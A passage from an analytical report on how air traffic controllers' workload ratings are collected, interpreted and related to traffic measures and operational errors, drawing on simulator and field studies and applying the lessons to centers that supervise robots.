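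This is a problem for anyone who averages only the answers received. Suppose a controller gets an ISA prompt every two minutes for 20 minutes. The numbers below are invented. The second column shows the rating she would have given if she had answered every prompt.

| Minute | Workload at that moment | Recorded answer | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
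| 8 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 10 | 5 | Missed | – |
| 12 | 5 | Missed | – |
| 14 | 5 | Missed | – |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Her average workload was 3.6, but the seven recorded answers average 3.0, which on the ISA scale is a comfortable busy pace. The highest recorded answer is 4, so the record doesn't show that she was overloaded for several minutes. Missing answers can bias a comparison between two displays in the same way. If the worse display makes people so busy that they stop answering, its average rating will fall and it may look better.

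Scoring a missed answer as the maximum, as Stein did with ATWIT and Maior and colleagues did with ISA, would give the correct average of 3.6 here because overload caused all three misses. Now suppose a colleague has a constant workload of 2 for 20 minutes and misses three prompts because he is looking the other way. His average should be 2.0, but this rule would raise it to 2.9 and record three moments of overload that never happened.

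Scoring missed answers as 10 can also make the ratings look more informative than they are. In the first set of runs of Stein's busiest simulation, the average rating reached 9.50 out of 10 in the last 15 minutes. If some of those tens were missed answers, the average partly reflects the scoring rule rather than what the controllers reported.

A missed answer should therefore have its own code, so that nobody confuses it with a rating. The analyst can then report the number of missed answers next to the average, and check how much they could matter by scoring them all as 1 and then all as 5. For the controller in the table, the average then ranges from 2.4 to 3.6. If one display still looks better than another at both ends of such a range, the missing answers don't affect the conclusion.

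The time taken to answer is useful too. In the table, the controller's last answer before the overload, at minute 8, took 14 seconds, about three times as long as before. Stein treated the delay as another indicator of how busy a controller was, and found that it was related to taskload. But the delay also shrinks with practice, as it did over Stein's training runs, so it is best to compare a person's delays with their own recent ones.

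This also affects how long the system should wait for an answer. ISA's 20-second limit ties each answer to a definite moment, but it turns many slow answers into misses. A longer limit keeps those answers but makes it less clear which moment they describe. A person who answers after 40 seconds may be rating the rush that kept her from answering or the calm that followed. People who have just finished a period of heavy work may also give a high rating by association, according to *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*.

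A reasonable solution is to keep each prompt open until shortly before the next one, ask people to rate their workload as it is when they answer, and store the times of both the prompt and the answer. This saves late answers that a 20-second limit would discard, and an analyst can still apply that limit later.

### Asking during live operations

Most of this experience comes from simulators, where a distracted controller can't cause a real collision. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* recommends using ISA in live field trials only if a person triggers each prompt, takes responsibility for avoiding distraction and can keep the operation safe. An automatic timer would not meet this condition, because it would flash even during an emergency.

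Prompts are safer when an observer triggers them, but the ratings are again biased toward quiet moments, because the observer will rightly leave a struggling controller alone. The observer should therefore log every prompt held back and why. In the analysis, a prompt held back because the controller was too busy is much like a missed answer.

An observer can also try out the method before anyone buys and programs equipment for it, in case it doesn't suit the work. For one or two workstations, the observer can switch a light on and off by hand and write down each answer and its time. This is accurate enough to reveal a serious drop in performance, according to the same guide. It takes too much of the observer's time for regular use.

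An observer could also rate the workload, which would not interrupt the controller. Two controllers from the FAA's Technical Center sat on either side of Stein's volunteers and rated their workload every 15 minutes. The observers' ratings had a median correlation of .91 with each other and correlated at .86 with the volunteers' own. These figures are inflated because the observers knew which simulation was running and could see which buttons the volunteers pressed. Observers also miss effort that doesn't show in behavior.

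### Asking afterwards

People fill in a post-task scale such as NASA-TLX after the work is finished, so it can't disturb the work, but it can only inform later decisions, such as how to staff the next shift.

A single rating given afterwards also relies on memory, and even an accurate one leaves out detail. In the first set of runs of one of Stein's moderately busy simulations, the average ATWIT rating rose from 4.40 in the first quarter of the hour to 7.73 in the third, then fell to 6.48 in the last. The average for the whole hour was 6.19. A controller who gave that rating afterwards would have remembered the hour well, but her answer would not show that she had needed help in the third quarter and not in the first.

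Ratings given after a session may still be good enough for comparing whole sessions. After each run, Stein's controllers also answered five questions about workload, busyness, thinking, stress and fatigue, and he found their answers a reasonably good guide to the ratings they had given during the run. But *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* reports that when controllers in a 1985 Eurocontrol trial filled in SWAT after an exercise, their answers could not distinguish heavy strain from light. Stein's three kinds of simulation differed greatly in difficulty, which may have made them easier to tell apart when controllers rated them from memory.

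A center can rely less on memory by asking for ratings at every break instead of at the end of the shift. People have already left the workstation by then, so the questions don't interrupt their work, and they have only an hour or two to remember. If the center keeps recordings, people can rewatch the busiest few minutes before rating them.

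## Reading a rating: what moves it and how people differ

A controller who presses 4 instead of 2 usually has more traffic than before. She may also be tired from an earlier rush, new to the sector, or someone who often presses 4. A supervisor who sees only the number can't tell these causes apart, so it helps to know how much of a rating comes from the traffic and what else can affect it.

### How closely ratings follow traffic

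Stein's ten en route controllers each worked six one-hour runs, two at each of three levels of traffic. The lowest level had no conflicts between aircraft and just kept the controller busy. The middle level had a few conflicts and more changes of altitude. The highest level had more conflicts, plus restricted areas that aircraft had to avoid, and Stein expected controllers to leave some tasks undone. The order of the levels varied between controllers, and none of them had the assistant who would normally help in a busy sector.

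The average ratings at the three levels were 3.14, 5.88 and 8.01 out of 10. Stein numbered the levels 1, 2 and 3 and found that they correlated .79 with the ratings, slightly less than the .86 correlation between the controllers' ratings and the observers'. The observers thought controllers were somewhat less effective when workload was high.

Of the traffic measures, the number of radio messages from the controller to pilots correlated most strongly with the ratings (.81), followed by the number of aircraft in the sector at one time (.78) and the number of flights handled (.65). The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that a measure accounts for, so even the best single measure accounted for only about 65%.

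Stein asked controllers what affected their workload in their everyday jobs, and their answers hint at influences that counting aircraft doesn't capture. Eight of the ten named the weather, five named the personalities of the controllers in neighboring sectors, and two named their own mood.

### Estimating ratings from traffic data

Stein used stepwise regression to build a formula that estimates workload ratings from traffic measures. This procedure adds measures one at a time and keeps only those that improve the estimate. It kept three from a list that the Mitre Corporation had proposed: how closely the aircraft were bunched together, the number of handoffs to other sectors, and the number of heading changes. Each additional handoff raised the estimated rating by about 0.2, and each additional heading change by about 0.1.

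The formula's estimates correlated with the controllers' ratings at R = .85, so the formula accounted for about 72% of the variation in the ratings (.85 squared). The summary at the front of Stein's report gives the figure as "about 85 percent", apparently because R was not squared. The higher figure makes the unexplained variation look about half as large as it was (15% instead of 28%).

When Stein let the procedure choose from everything the simulator had recorded, R rose to .903, or about 82% of the variation. But several of the added measures describe the controller more than the traffic, such as how long aircraft waited for her to accept them, how much time she spent talking to pilots and how many keyboard errors she made. These can show that a controller is already busy, but nobody can know them in advance. R was again .85 with four measures that an airspace expert considered predictable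 (bunching, the number of flights, handoffs in and handoffs out), which makes that result more useful for forecasting.

A formula can estimate ratings well without identifying what makes the work hard. In the end-of-week questionnaire, controllers rated the contribution of altitude changes to workload at 8 out of 10 on average. Yet in the larger formula, more altitude changes lowered the estimated rating. The measures overlap, so once the formula includes the time spent talking to pilots, the weight on altitude changes no longer reflects their full effect. Such weights are therefore a poor basis for a center to decide which tasks to take away from people.

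These results probably also overstate how well the formulas work. Stein tested each formula on the same 240 quarter-hour averages he had used to build it, and his widely spaced traffic levels probably raised the figures too.

Later predictors had mixed success. *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings* (Crutchfield and Rosenberg, 2007) describes a formula by Manning and colleagues that accounted for 72% of the variation in ratings. However, those ratings were instructors' judgments of recorded traffic, not the controllers' own. The paper's own comparison is even further removed from experienced workload, because two former controllers rated a simulation in which software controlled the traffic. The best formulas in that comparison used the number of activities, weighted by priority.

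Some models predict workload using only information available in advance, while others also follow the effects of the controller's actions. Ibáñez-Gijón, Travieso and colleagues (2023) call these open-loop and closed-loop models in *Experimental validation of COMETA model of mental workload in air traffic control*. COMETA was originally open-loop, but in the new version the estimate changes as the controller resolves conflicts or lets them develop. The researchers tested the new version on 24 students with no experience of air traffic control, who handled 6 or 12 aircraft in airspace of varying complexity, and reported that it predicted workload successfully. In an earlier test, the original version's estimates had a rank correlation of .85 with ISA ratings, but its developers had used ISA ratings to tune it.

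The main difficulty for a center that supervises robots is that these formulas depend on the equipment. Crutchfield and Rosenberg point out that a formula based on message counts seems to assume that a message sent by new technology takes as much effort as a spoken one. A formula based on counts of a remote assistant's requests has the same problem. If new software shows her a blocked road more clearly, each request will take less effort, and the center will have to refit its formula.

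### What a rating adds to the traffic data

If traffic data account for 72% of the variation in ratings, a center may not need to interrupt controllers to ask for ratings when planning next month's staffing, because planners want to know how hard the work will be for a typical person.

During a shift, the remaining 28% may be the valuable part, because it includes whatever makes this controller's workload different from other people's in the same traffic. If the formula gives 6 and she presses 9, she may have noticed a conflict late or slept badly, and a supervisor couldn't learn either from a count of aircraft. But the 28% also includes careless button presses and features of the traffic that the formula leaves out, and Stein's analysis doesn't separate these sources.

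Mitre's measures accounted for 87% of the variation in the observers' ratings, but 73% of the variation in the controllers' own ratings. The same two observers rated all ten controllers, so differences in how the controllers used the scale could not directly affect the observers' ratings. The gap may come partly from differences between controllers and partly from the observers knowing which level was running.

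A center could learn more by subtracting the formula's estimate from each rating. If one person's ratings are a point above the estimate week after week, the difference is probably personal. If the difference appears during particular hours and coincides with unfinished tasks or slow responses, the rating contains information that the formula lacks. If the difference shows no pattern, the ratings add little to the formula.

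All nine controllers whom Stein asked thought that predicting workload was feasible, and six said that controllers already did it from their flight strips. However, six of the nine did not want a computer's forecast at their own workstation. Stein noted that the forecast's designers had meant it for managers.

### When a few more aircraft make a large difference

In a formula like Stein's, each additional aircraft adds the same amount to the rating. Lee, Mercer and colleagues (2005) argue in *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density* that workload stays fairly low until traffic reaches a critical level and then rises steeply.

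The researchers began with an informal test to find the most traffic a controller could handle in each of three simulated sectors. After each run, the controllers and supervisors agreed on whether the traffic had been manageable, and the researchers added four aircraft or removed two. The group defined traffic as unmanageable once the controller had lost the picture. In one sector, the average number of aircraft during the busiest ten minutes was 17.2 when the group called the workload moderate and 22.7 when they called it unmanageable. In another, the numbers were 15 and 18.7.

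Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference between moderate and unmanageable traffic doesn't prove that the relationship between traffic and workload is curved. They found more direct evidence in a later simulation, where controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes. The ratings were low up to about 16 aircraft, then climbed quickly between 16 and 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

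Hah, Willems and Phillips, in *The Effect of Air Traffic Increase on Controller Workload*, disagreed. They pointed out that Lee's full analysis used ratings from only three controllers and did not test whether the S-curve's advantage was statistically significant. In their own simulation, six pairs of controllers handled between 14 and 38 aircraft. A straight line fitted the lead controllers' ratings about as well as any curve:

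Rating = 0.306 × number of aircraft − 3.373

This gives a rating of 2.7 for 20 aircraft, 5.2 for 28 and 7.3 for 35. The number of aircraft accounted for 52% of the variation, close to the 60% in Stein's experiment and the average of 53% for Lee's three controllers. *Subjective workload ratings and eye movement activity measures* (2005), another FAA report, also found a linear increase.

When Hah and colleagues looked only at moments with 26 aircraft or fewer, the number of aircraft accounted for just 3% of the variation in ratings, down from 52% across the full range. A narrower range would weaken the relationship anyway, but this is a large drop, and it fits Lee's account better than theirs. Perhaps the ratings barely rose until traffic reached the mid-twenties, and the straight line averaged the flat and steep parts together.

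The curve may also depend on how researchers measure taskload. In *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, Fürstenau and Radüntz (2022) found that ISA ratings followed a power law, meaning they were proportional to the amount of controllers' radio communication raised to a fixed power.

The shape matters to anyone who wants to act early. If a controller with 16 aircraft receives six more, her rating should rise by about two points on a ten-point scale if the straight line is right, but she could go from comfortable to overloaded if the S-curve is right. The controllers in Lee's study said that near the limit they might feel fine until one more problem, even a pilot's request for a new altitude, became too much. A low rating therefore describes only the current workload, and a supervisor should check separately how much more work is coming.

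### How changes of strategy hide rising taskload

Ratings might stay flat and then jump partly because people change how they work. When Stein asked his volunteers how they usually dealt with high workload, six said they gave aircraft direct headings if the next sector would accept them, four said they got help, and three said they turned aircraft in circles before the picture became confusing. Each of these makes the traffic easier to handle, so the rating may hardly rise as aircraft are added. Once a controller has used them all, nothing offsets the work of another aircraft, and the rating may jump.

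Two controllers can also give the same rating while handling traffic differently. In one of the sectors that Lee and colleagues tested, one controller mostly changed aircraft's routes and the other mostly changed their altitudes. In all three sectors, the second controller also used the display more to keep track of aircraft, for example by showing their planned routes. This controller did so less when traffic became unmanageable than when it was just below that level, perhaps because there was no longer time.

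The two controllers nevertheless agreed about their workload, which Lee and colleagues found interesting. But the procedure required the group to reach a consensus after each run, so the agreement is weak evidence that their workload was the same.

A remote assistant might likewise answer requests faster by looking at fewer camera views. Her workload rating would stay at 3, but her checks would be less thorough. A center that records how people handle each request can look for such changes when requests increase but ratings don't.

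### What happened earlier in the shift

The same traffic can get a higher rating later in a shift. In *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control*, Edwards, Gabets and colleagues had eight retired or former controllers work two 90-minute simulations. Traffic went from high to low to high in one, and from low to high to low in the other. Each level lasted 20 minutes, with a 10-minute transition before the next. The controllers rated their workload every three minutes on a six-point version of ISA.

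| Simulation | Minutes 0–20 | Minutes 31–50 | Minutes 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, high | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Low, high, low | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |

In the second simulation, the controllers rated the light traffic at 2.78 before the busy period and 3.33 after it, although the number of aircraft was similar. The difference was statistically significant. Edwards and colleagues concluded that workload ratings depend partly on what came before.

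However, a preceding busy period can't fully explain the higher rating of 3.33. Light traffic also followed a busy period in the first simulation, but its average rating was only 2.87, almost the same as for light traffic at the start. The controllers gave the higher rating only after they had worked for an hour. Fatigue is a plausible cause, because their fatigue ratings also rose over the second simulation.

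Edwards and colleagues suggest that the order of the levels also matters. Controllers who start with heavy traffic may use a quiet spell to recover and prepare for the next rush, whereas those who start with little to do may become less alert and find later work more tiring. This would explain why fatigue rose significantly only in the second simulation. The study had eight people and two orders, so it is hard to separate this explanation from ordinary tiredness.

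A rating that stays high after a rush is still useful to a supervisor because it may mean that the person needs a break, even though the queue is short. It would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that the current work is too hard, or to compare ratings from one person's first hour with ratings from another's third.

### People who rarely press the high buttons

Some people use only part of the scale. Fincannon and Ahlstrom suggested that experts mostly stay in the lower part. More worryingly, in three of the six teams Hah and colleagues studied, the lead controllers did not give high ratings even when they had more than 30 aircraft and were having difficulty controlling them.

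Controllers' ratings may differ for several reasons. A controller with 20 years' experience may compare the simulation with the worst storm of her career and rate it a 5. Another may be too busy to notice how badly things are going, or may not want to admit it. Stein wrote that the controllers in his study found it very difficult to admit that they had lost the picture, although four did after runs with the heaviest traffic.

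Raters who use only part of the scale can also distort conclusions about how much work is safe. Hah and colleagues took a rating of 5 as the limit and estimated that a pair of controllers with new tools could handle about 28 aircraft, a third more than in a typical busy sector at the time. But their line averages the ratings of all six teams. If half the teams gave low ratings while they were struggling, the average reaches 5 at a higher number of aircraft than it should, and 28 may already be too many.

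A supervisor needs other signs for such people. The supervisors in Lee and colleagues' study said they judged when a controller was near her limit by watching her body language and listening to her speech. These cues could be harder to find in a robot center, where people may work in separate rooms or say little aloud.

### Comparing one person with another

A personal baseline is a record of the ratings someone normally gives. It can be used to judge whether a rating is high for that person. The usual method is to subtract the person's average from the rating and divide by their standard deviation, which measures how far their ratings typically lie from the average.

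Suppose controller A's ISA ratings average 2.0 and controller B's average 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both press 4, A's rating is (4 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 4 standard deviations above A's average, and B's is (4 − 3.5) / 0.5 = 1 standard deviation above B's average.

| Rating | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 above normal | 1 below normal |
| 4 | 4 above normal | 1 above normal |
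| 5 | 6 above normal | 3 above normal |

Compared with the baseline, A's 4 is very unusual and calls for attention, even if the center would normally wait for a 5. The baseline also allows for people who use only the lower buttons, since a small rise counts for more when someone's ratings seldom vary.

But the table also shows two problems. A's rating of 3 is two standard deviations above normal, yet on the ISA scale it means a comfortable busy pace. And B can never be more than three standard deviations above normal, because the scale ends at 5. If a center sent help only at four standard deviations above normal, A would get it for a 4, but B would not get it even for a 5.

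B's ratings average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because ISA ratings are whole numbers, B must have pressed 3 half the time and 4 the other half. A 4 on ISA is a level that the person could not keep up for very long, so B reports an unsustainable workload for half the shift, and this counts as normal in B's baseline.

Whether to subtract B's average depends on why it is high:

- **B uses the scale differently.** B may press 4 in situations where A would press 2. Subtracting the average removes this difference, which is what a baseline is for.
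- **B has more work.** B's desk may simply get more traffic. The baseline then hides chronic overload, and the center should move some of the work.
- **B finds the same work harder.** B may be less experienced or use more laborious methods. The extra workload is real, and B may need training or a lighter load.

A center could distinguish between these explanations by giving A and B the same simulated hour of work. If both now average 2.0, B's desk is probably the cause. If B still averages 3.5, the cause is either how B uses the scale or how much effort B puts in. Asking B which tasks had to be postponed, and checking the answer against the recording, would help to tell which.

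None of these studies tested baselines, so it is unclear how much they would improve decisions. The nearest evidence comes from *Competent, Not Necessarily Confident* (Hagl, Hunger and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen controllers at the Maastricht center each worked five simulated runs of about 40 minutes, and afterwards rated three statements about their workload from 1 to 6. Stable differences between people accounted for 23% of the variation in answers about having to engage one's mental resources strongly, 40% for being able to apply effective strategies, and only 1% for being able to keep going for a normal working period.

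A baseline can correct only for these stable differences, so on this evidence its usefulness depends greatly on which question is asked. It would help very little with the last statement. However, Hagl and colleagues asked their questions after each run, and the results might be different for ratings given every two minutes.

Their study also shows why a baseline should come from familiar work. The controllers worked two runs in sectors they were qualified for and three in sectors they were not. A software tool had judged from their experience whether they could handle each unfamiliar sector. The average rating for having to engage their mental resources was 2.79 in familiar sectors and 4.06 in unfamiliar ones that the tool had judged unsuitable. Heart rate variability, which the researchers used as a sign of stress, barely changed. If a center moved someone to new routes or a new type of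 robot, it could mistake the resulting rise in ratings for a bad day, or include it in the baseline and miss later overload.

A baseline that updates automatically can hide a gradual increase. Suppose a person's average rating rises by 0.3 a month as the center adds robots, from 2.0 to 3.5 in five months. With a standard deviation of 0.5, each month's average is only 0.6 standard deviations above the previous one, so no month looks alarming. The center should keep the original baseline and also track the unadjusted average, which would show that the person has gone from relaxed to reporting a 4 about half the time.

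## Judging whether a high rating warns of an error

A center that sends help whenever someone gives a high workload rating assumes that an error has become more likely. Three separate claims could support that assumption:

- **Ratings are higher when errors happen.** This could be true merely because making an error is stressful, in which case the rating comes too late.
- **Ratings rise before errors.** A supervisor needs this to be true, and needs enough time between the rating and the error to do something.
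- **Ratings add to the warning that traffic data give.** If they don't, the center can count aircraft or robots and leave people to their work.

To test all three properly, researchers would have to collect ratings during many thousands of hours of real work, together with traffic counts and the time of every error. They can more easily run simulations, where they can collect ratings but see few errors, or start from real errors, for which nobody recorded a rating at the time.

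### Ratings and performance in simulators

Stein's observers tended to rate controllers as less effective when they rated workload as high. The correlation was −.55, so the workload ratings accounted for about 30% of the variation in the effectiveness ratings. However, the same observers gave both ratings, and they knew which level of traffic was running. Someone watching a crowded radar display may expect mistakes and mark the controller down. Willems and Truitt thought that such expectations might partly explain why their observers gave lower marks in heavy traffic.

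Ratings from the people doing the work have been less consistent. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) had 12 air traffic instructors control simulated traffic in half-hour runs and fill in a version of NASA-TLX after each one. An expert counted how many of 27 aspects of their work were less than satisfactory. The expert also counted the actions still needed at the end of the run to move each flight out of the sector, since a more efficient controller should have fewer left. The researchers also measured situation awareness in several ways and used stepwise regression to find which measures predicted performance.

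Controllers who reported higher mental demand on the NASA-TLX got worse evaluations from the expert in the runs where they rated their own awareness, but better ones in the runs where the researchers telephoned them with questions. Durso and colleagues concluded that mental demand was an unreliable predictor. In one set of runs, effort ratings predicted the number of actions left undone, but the direction is unclear. According to the paper's text, controllers who reported less effort left fewer actions undone, while the table of results has the opposite sign.

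With 12 controllers, one or two unusual ones could reverse a result. The procedure also accepted measures at a significance level of .15 instead of the usual .05, so a measure was more likely to be included by chance. In three of the four simulations with both performance measures, the expert's evaluations were almost unrelated to the number of actions left undone. In the fourth, controllers with better evaluations tended to leave more undone. A rating that predicted one kind of poor performance might therefore not predict the other.

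In *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, Edwards, Homola and colleagues varied how much of the work they gave to software. Eight former controllers worked four one-hour simulations with about 20% more traffic than the sector's usual maximum of 18 aircraft. They gave an ISA rating every three minutes and entered a command whenever they saw that two aircraft were on course to come too close.

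The controllers' average rating was lowest, at 3.09, when detecting conflicts was their only task. It was highest, at 3.71, when they also passed aircraft between sectors and decided on requests from pilots. The highest average rating did not coincide with the slowest detection. Controllers were slowest when detecting conflicts was their only task, taking 340 seconds on average from the moment both aircraft were visible. They were fastest, at 282 seconds, when they also accepted and handed off aircraft, a workload they rated at 3.46.

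The routine handoffs may have helped by making the controllers look at every aircraft. But the delay could also have been deliberate. Edwards and colleagues pointed out that controllers with time to spare often wait to see whether a conflict will develop, because this avoids unnecessary instructions. In that case, the extra minute would not mean they were performing worse.

Controllers report trying to protect their performance when workload is high. Edwards, Sharples and colleagues, in *Identifying Markers of Performance Decline in Air Traffic Controllers*, interviewed 22 controllers at the Maastricht center. All said they watched for signs that they or their colleagues were nearing a limit. In heavy traffic, the signs included being surprised by radio calls, having no backup plan and thinking fewer minutes ahead. Controllers who noticed these signs would change how they worked, for example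 by giving up some efficiency to keep every aircraft safe.

A controller who presses 5 has noticed that she is overloaded and may already be taking more care, so a colleague who presses 3 because he hasn't noticed that he is overloaded could be more likely to make an error. One interviewee said "it might end in tears" when people don't know they are below their best and carry on as usual.

### Real errors and the traffic at the time

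*An Examination of the Operational Error Database* (Rodgers, 1993) brought together two studies of errors at US en route centers. In one, Schroeder and Nye analyzed 2,048 operational errors and "deviations" from 1985 to 1988. In a deviation, an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without approval but stayed far enough from other aircraft. After each event, an investigator at the center recorded how many aircraft the controller had been handling and rated the complexity of the traffic from 1 to 5.

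| Complexity | Events | Share of events | Average number of aircraft | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 155 | 8% | 4.0 | 1–13 |
| 2 | 356 | 17% | 6.0 | 1–17 |
| 3 (average) | 800 | 39% | 8.7 | 1–25 |
| 4 | 576 | 28% | 11.4 | 3–35 |
| 5 (complex) | 161 | 8% | 14.3 | 5–40 |

About 64% of the events happened at average complexity or below. Controllers may simply spend most of their time in moderate traffic, so this figure doesn't show that heavy traffic is safer or that controllers concentrate harder in it. To compare the risks, researchers need to know how much time controllers spend at each level, and Schroeder and Nye acknowledged that they did not have this information.

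Controllers were handling 12 or more aircraft in 24% of the events. Dividing 24% by the share of working time they spend with that many aircraft, which is the missing information, would give the error rate in such traffic as a multiple of the average rate.

| Share of working time with 12 or more aircraft | Error rate compared with average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24 / 10 = 2.4 times |
| 24% | 24 / 24 = 1.0 times |
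| 40% | 24 / 40 = 0.6 times |

The same 24% could therefore mean that heavy traffic is more than twice as risky as average or that it is considerably safer. Comparing centers doesn't settle which is true. Controllers had 12 or more aircraft in 7% of the events at Los Angeles and 65% of those at Anchorage, but the difference may only reflect how often controllers at each center handle that many.

Even if researchers knew the hours, they would still have to decide what a higher error rate means. Six aircraft make 15 pairs that could come too close, and 12 aircraft make 66. Errors per hour could rise fourfold because there are more pairs, even if the controller handles each pair as carefully as before. That increase would still be a good reason to reduce the traffic, but a center could predict it just by counting aircraft.

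Investigators gave the complexity ratings after the event, knowing that something had gone wrong. They called one situation with 13 aircraft easy and another with five complex. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, noted that investigators typically had little or no training in what to include. More importantly, the investigators were rating taskload. Nobody had asked the controllers how hard they were working, so the investigators' ratings can't show whether the controllers would have rated their own workload as high.

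Comparing errors with each other doesn't require exposure data. In the second study, Rodgers and Nye asked whether errors were more serious when traffic was heavier. They compared 737 minor errors with 315 moderate ones, classified by how close the aircraft came. Controllers were handling an average of 8.35 aircraft during the minor errors and 8.50 during the moderate ones. Average complexity was also nearly the same, at 3.02 and 3.09. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 15 errors were major, too few to analyze in the same way.

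Schroeder and Nye also looked at whether the causes of events changed with how heavy traffic was relative to each center's normal level. Mistakes in updating flight strips or computer entries contributed to 16% of events in the lightest traffic and 37% in the heaviest. This is plausible, since updating records is one of the first tasks busy controllers put off.

Poor briefings when one controller took over from another contributed to 2% of events in the lightest traffic and 10% in the heaviest. The 10% figure rests on only nine events, and controllers may also change places more often when traffic is heavy. Still, the difference is a reason for caution about sending relief at the busiest moment, because the person taking over has to learn the whole situation from someone who has little time to explain it.

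### Ratings just before an error

Endsley and Rodgers came closer to testing whether ratings rise before an error. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta center watched replays of radar data with the matching voice recordings. The replays showed the last ten minutes before real errors from 1993 and 1994, in airspace where the controllers were qualified to work. Each controller watched up to three errors, and the analysis covered 14 errors in all.

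Each replay stopped twice, first two minutes before the error and then when it happened. The screen went blank, and the controllers marked the aircraft they remembered on a map and answered questions about them. They then filled in NASA-TLX, rating the workload they would expect if they were controlling this traffic themselves.

Their ratings were significantly higher at the second stop, although the number of aircraft had not risen. The ratings therefore seem to show a change in workload that an aircraft count would miss, which is what a center would want. But the second rating came at the moment of the error, so the result shows only that ratings were higher when errors happened. To test whether ratings warn of an error, the researchers would have needed to compare those from two minutes before the error with ratings of routine traffic, which the controllers did not watch. The second stop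 also always came later in the replay, and perhaps ratings would rise between the eighth and tenth minutes of any replay.

The ratings on the separate dimensions suggest that the controllers were at least partly reacting to the error. From the reported test statistics, the difference between the two stops accounted for about 28% of the variation in the performance ratings and 22% in frustration, but only about 5% in mental demand and 5% in effort. People who have just watched two aircraft come too close would naturally feel frustrated and think they would have done badly. If growing demands had caused the errors, the ratings for mental demand and effort should have risen more clearly. Endsley and Rodgers acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether higher workload had caused the errors or the errors had raised the ratings.

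It is also hard to know how well an onlooker can judge workload. The controllers in this study did not have to talk to pilots or carry out a plan, which would make the work feel easier, but they had to follow someone else's plan without being able to ask about it. The number of aircraft accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their ratings, compared with about 60% in Stein's experiment, where controllers rated their own work.

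Onlookers may also know less about the traffic than the person controlling it. At the stops, the Atlanta controllers gave the correct heading for 48% of the aircraft they remembered and the correct altitude for 60%. Endsley and Rodgers compared these results with a 1991 study by Mogford and Tansley, in which trainees controlling simulated traffic scored 82% for heading and 73% for altitude.

The replays suggest a limit on how early any rating could warn of an error. At the first stop, the controllers watching had to name any pairs of aircraft that had lost separation or would lose it on their current courses. For ten of the 14 errors, none of them named the pair that would come too close two minutes later. If several qualified people watching the screen can't yet see a conflict, the controller handling the traffic probably can't either, so it won't affect her rating. She might still give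 a high rating at that point because she is generally busy, but the center may be able to learn that from the traffic.

### What ratings could add to traffic data

Suppose that errors happen in 4 of every 10,000 five-minute intervals with heavy traffic and in 1 of every 10,000 with lighter traffic, and that traffic is heavy 10% of the time. Errors then happen in an average of 1.3 of every 10,000 intervals. Now suppose that a controller presses 5 at random during heavy traffic and never during lighter traffic. Errors will be about three times as common when she presses 5 as they are on average (4 / 1.3), even though her rating adds no information about errors beyond what the aircraft count already provides.

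To find out whether ratings help predict errors beyond what traffic data can, a researcher has to compare high and low ratings in similar traffic. If errors are still more common when ratings are high, the ratings contain information that the traffic data don't. The researcher also needs a good measure of traffic, because a poor one would make the ratings look more useful than they are.

Some traffic measures distinguish errors from routine work fairly well. In *Logistic Regression Analysis of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics*, Pfleiderer, Scroggins and Manning (2009) compared 119 errors at the Indianapolis center with 119 randomly chosen samples of routine traffic. They used logistic regression to estimate how likely each sample was to have come from an error, based on measures such as the number of handoffs and heading changes. They analyzed low-altitude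 and high-altitude sectors separately.

| Sectors | Errors correctly identified | Routine samples wrongly identified as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Low altitude | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| High altitude | 60 of 79 (76%) | 15 of 79 (19%) |

Crossing flight paths made the most difference. Each additional crossing nearly tripled the odds that a low-altitude sample came from an error and doubled the odds for a high-altitude sample. In high-altitude sectors, each additional heading change raised the odds by 36%, and each additional aircraft changing altitude raised them by 27%. The researchers did not test the number of aircraft. A center that only counts aircraft, or robots, may therefore miss the more useful traffic data.

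The formulas would probably perform worse in practice than these results suggest. The researchers tested the formulas on the same samples they had used to build them. The errors came from more than two years of traffic, but the routine samples all came from three days in May 2003. An error also usually involves two aircraft whose paths cross, so the number of crossings may partly describe the error instead of predicting it.

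Heading changes raise a similar problem, because a controller who sees an error developing will turn aircraft to avoid it. Pfleiderer and colleagues adjusted the data to allow for this. Pfleiderer and Manning had not done so in a 2007 version of the study, which also used routine samples from more than a year after the last of the errors. The newer formulas are an improvement, but Pfleiderer and colleagues wrote that they would not be accurate enough for most automated tools.

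The next step would be to add controllers' ratings to such a formula and see whether it identified more errors. Pfleiderer and colleagues could not try this because the Indianapolis data contained no ratings. Endsley and Rodgers's replays allow a rough comparison, though for awareness rather than errors. The number of aircraft accounted for 33% of the variation in the share of aircraft that the controllers remembered, and their workload ratings accounted for only 6%.

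This comparison is somewhat biased against the ratings. The controllers remembered eight aircraft on average. Someone who can remember eight will report all of them when there are eight but only half when there are 16, so the share reported falls as the number of aircraft rises, whatever the person's workload. The ratings also came from onlookers. Ratings from the people doing the work might add more, but these studies don't provide evidence that they do.

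### Errors without a high rating

Controllers often fail to notice a developing error, and an error they haven't noticed can't raise their ratings. Endsley and Rodgers had information about the controller's awareness for 12 of the 14 errors. In eight of those 12, the controller had not noticed the error when it happened.

The causes were mostly ordinary lapses. Some controllers were attending to other aircraft, forgot one, or misheard what a pilot read back. Others expected an aircraft to climb or descend faster than it did. The researchers named high workload as a problem in only one case. One of the unnoticed errors happened with three aircraft in the sector and the lowest complexity rating. The controller turned one aircraft too late to avoid another that was descending slowly.

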